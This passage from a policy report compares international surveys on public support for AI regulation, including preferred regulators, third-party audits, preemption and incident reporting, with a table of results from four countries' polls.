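The University of Melbourne and KPMG study, which allows the widest comparison, surveyed 48,340 people between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Government News' *Mandate for stronger AI regulation*. People rated five possible sources of regulation separately, and each had majority support. International law had the most support (76%), followed by joint regulation by industry, government and existing regulators (71%), government or existing regulators (69%), industry (65%) and a dedicated AI regulator (64%).

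International law had majority support in every country, from 60% to 86%, and ranked first in most of them. But people didn't have to give anything up to support it. When the Safe AI Campaign's pollster asked Australians which one party should be most responsible for managing AI risks, only 9% chose international bodies.

| Survey | How people answered | Government or regulator | Companies | International |
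|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 47 countries | Rated each separately | 69% | 65% | 76% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, Britain | Could choose several | Independent regulator 58% | 58% | Not reported |
| Safe AI Campaign, Australia | Chose one | 38% | 27% | 9% |
| Angus Reid Institute, Canada | Chose one of two | 68% | 16% | Not offered |

As in the American polls, government's clear lead over companies shrinks or disappears when people can choose both. In Britain, where regulators and companies tied overall, people aged 18 to 44 favoured the companies and those over 55 favoured a regulator.

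A dedicated AI regulator ranked low in the international study, while 80% of Americans wanted a new federal agency. The difference may be because the international study offered existing regulators as an alternative and the American question did not. At least a third of the international respondents wanted both government and industry to regulate AI.

Audits ranked last among the eight safeguards in the study. Across the 47 countries, 74% of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if an independent third party vouched for it, compared with 84% if its accuracy and reliability were monitored and 84% if there were laws or policies on responsible use. People may not have known who the third party would be or what it would check.

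### Questions that only Americans get

None of these foreign surveys included a question on preemption like the American ones. Canada and Australia are also federations, but the Angus Reid question referred to "Canadian governments" together, and the Australian one offered only "government". In the Canadian poll, someone who wants their province to regulate AI would have given the same answer as someone who wants Ottawa to do it.

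The nearest European equivalent would be to ask Germans whether Germany should be free to add stricter rules to the AI Act. The 47-country study asked about both national and international regulation, but respondents could support both, and nothing in the question suggested that an international law would override a national one.

Of these surveys from other countries, only the University of Queensland's partly covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Noetel's summary combines them with testing and audits in one approximate figure, so it doesn't show whether Australians support reporting rules more strongly than fines, as Massachusetts voters do.
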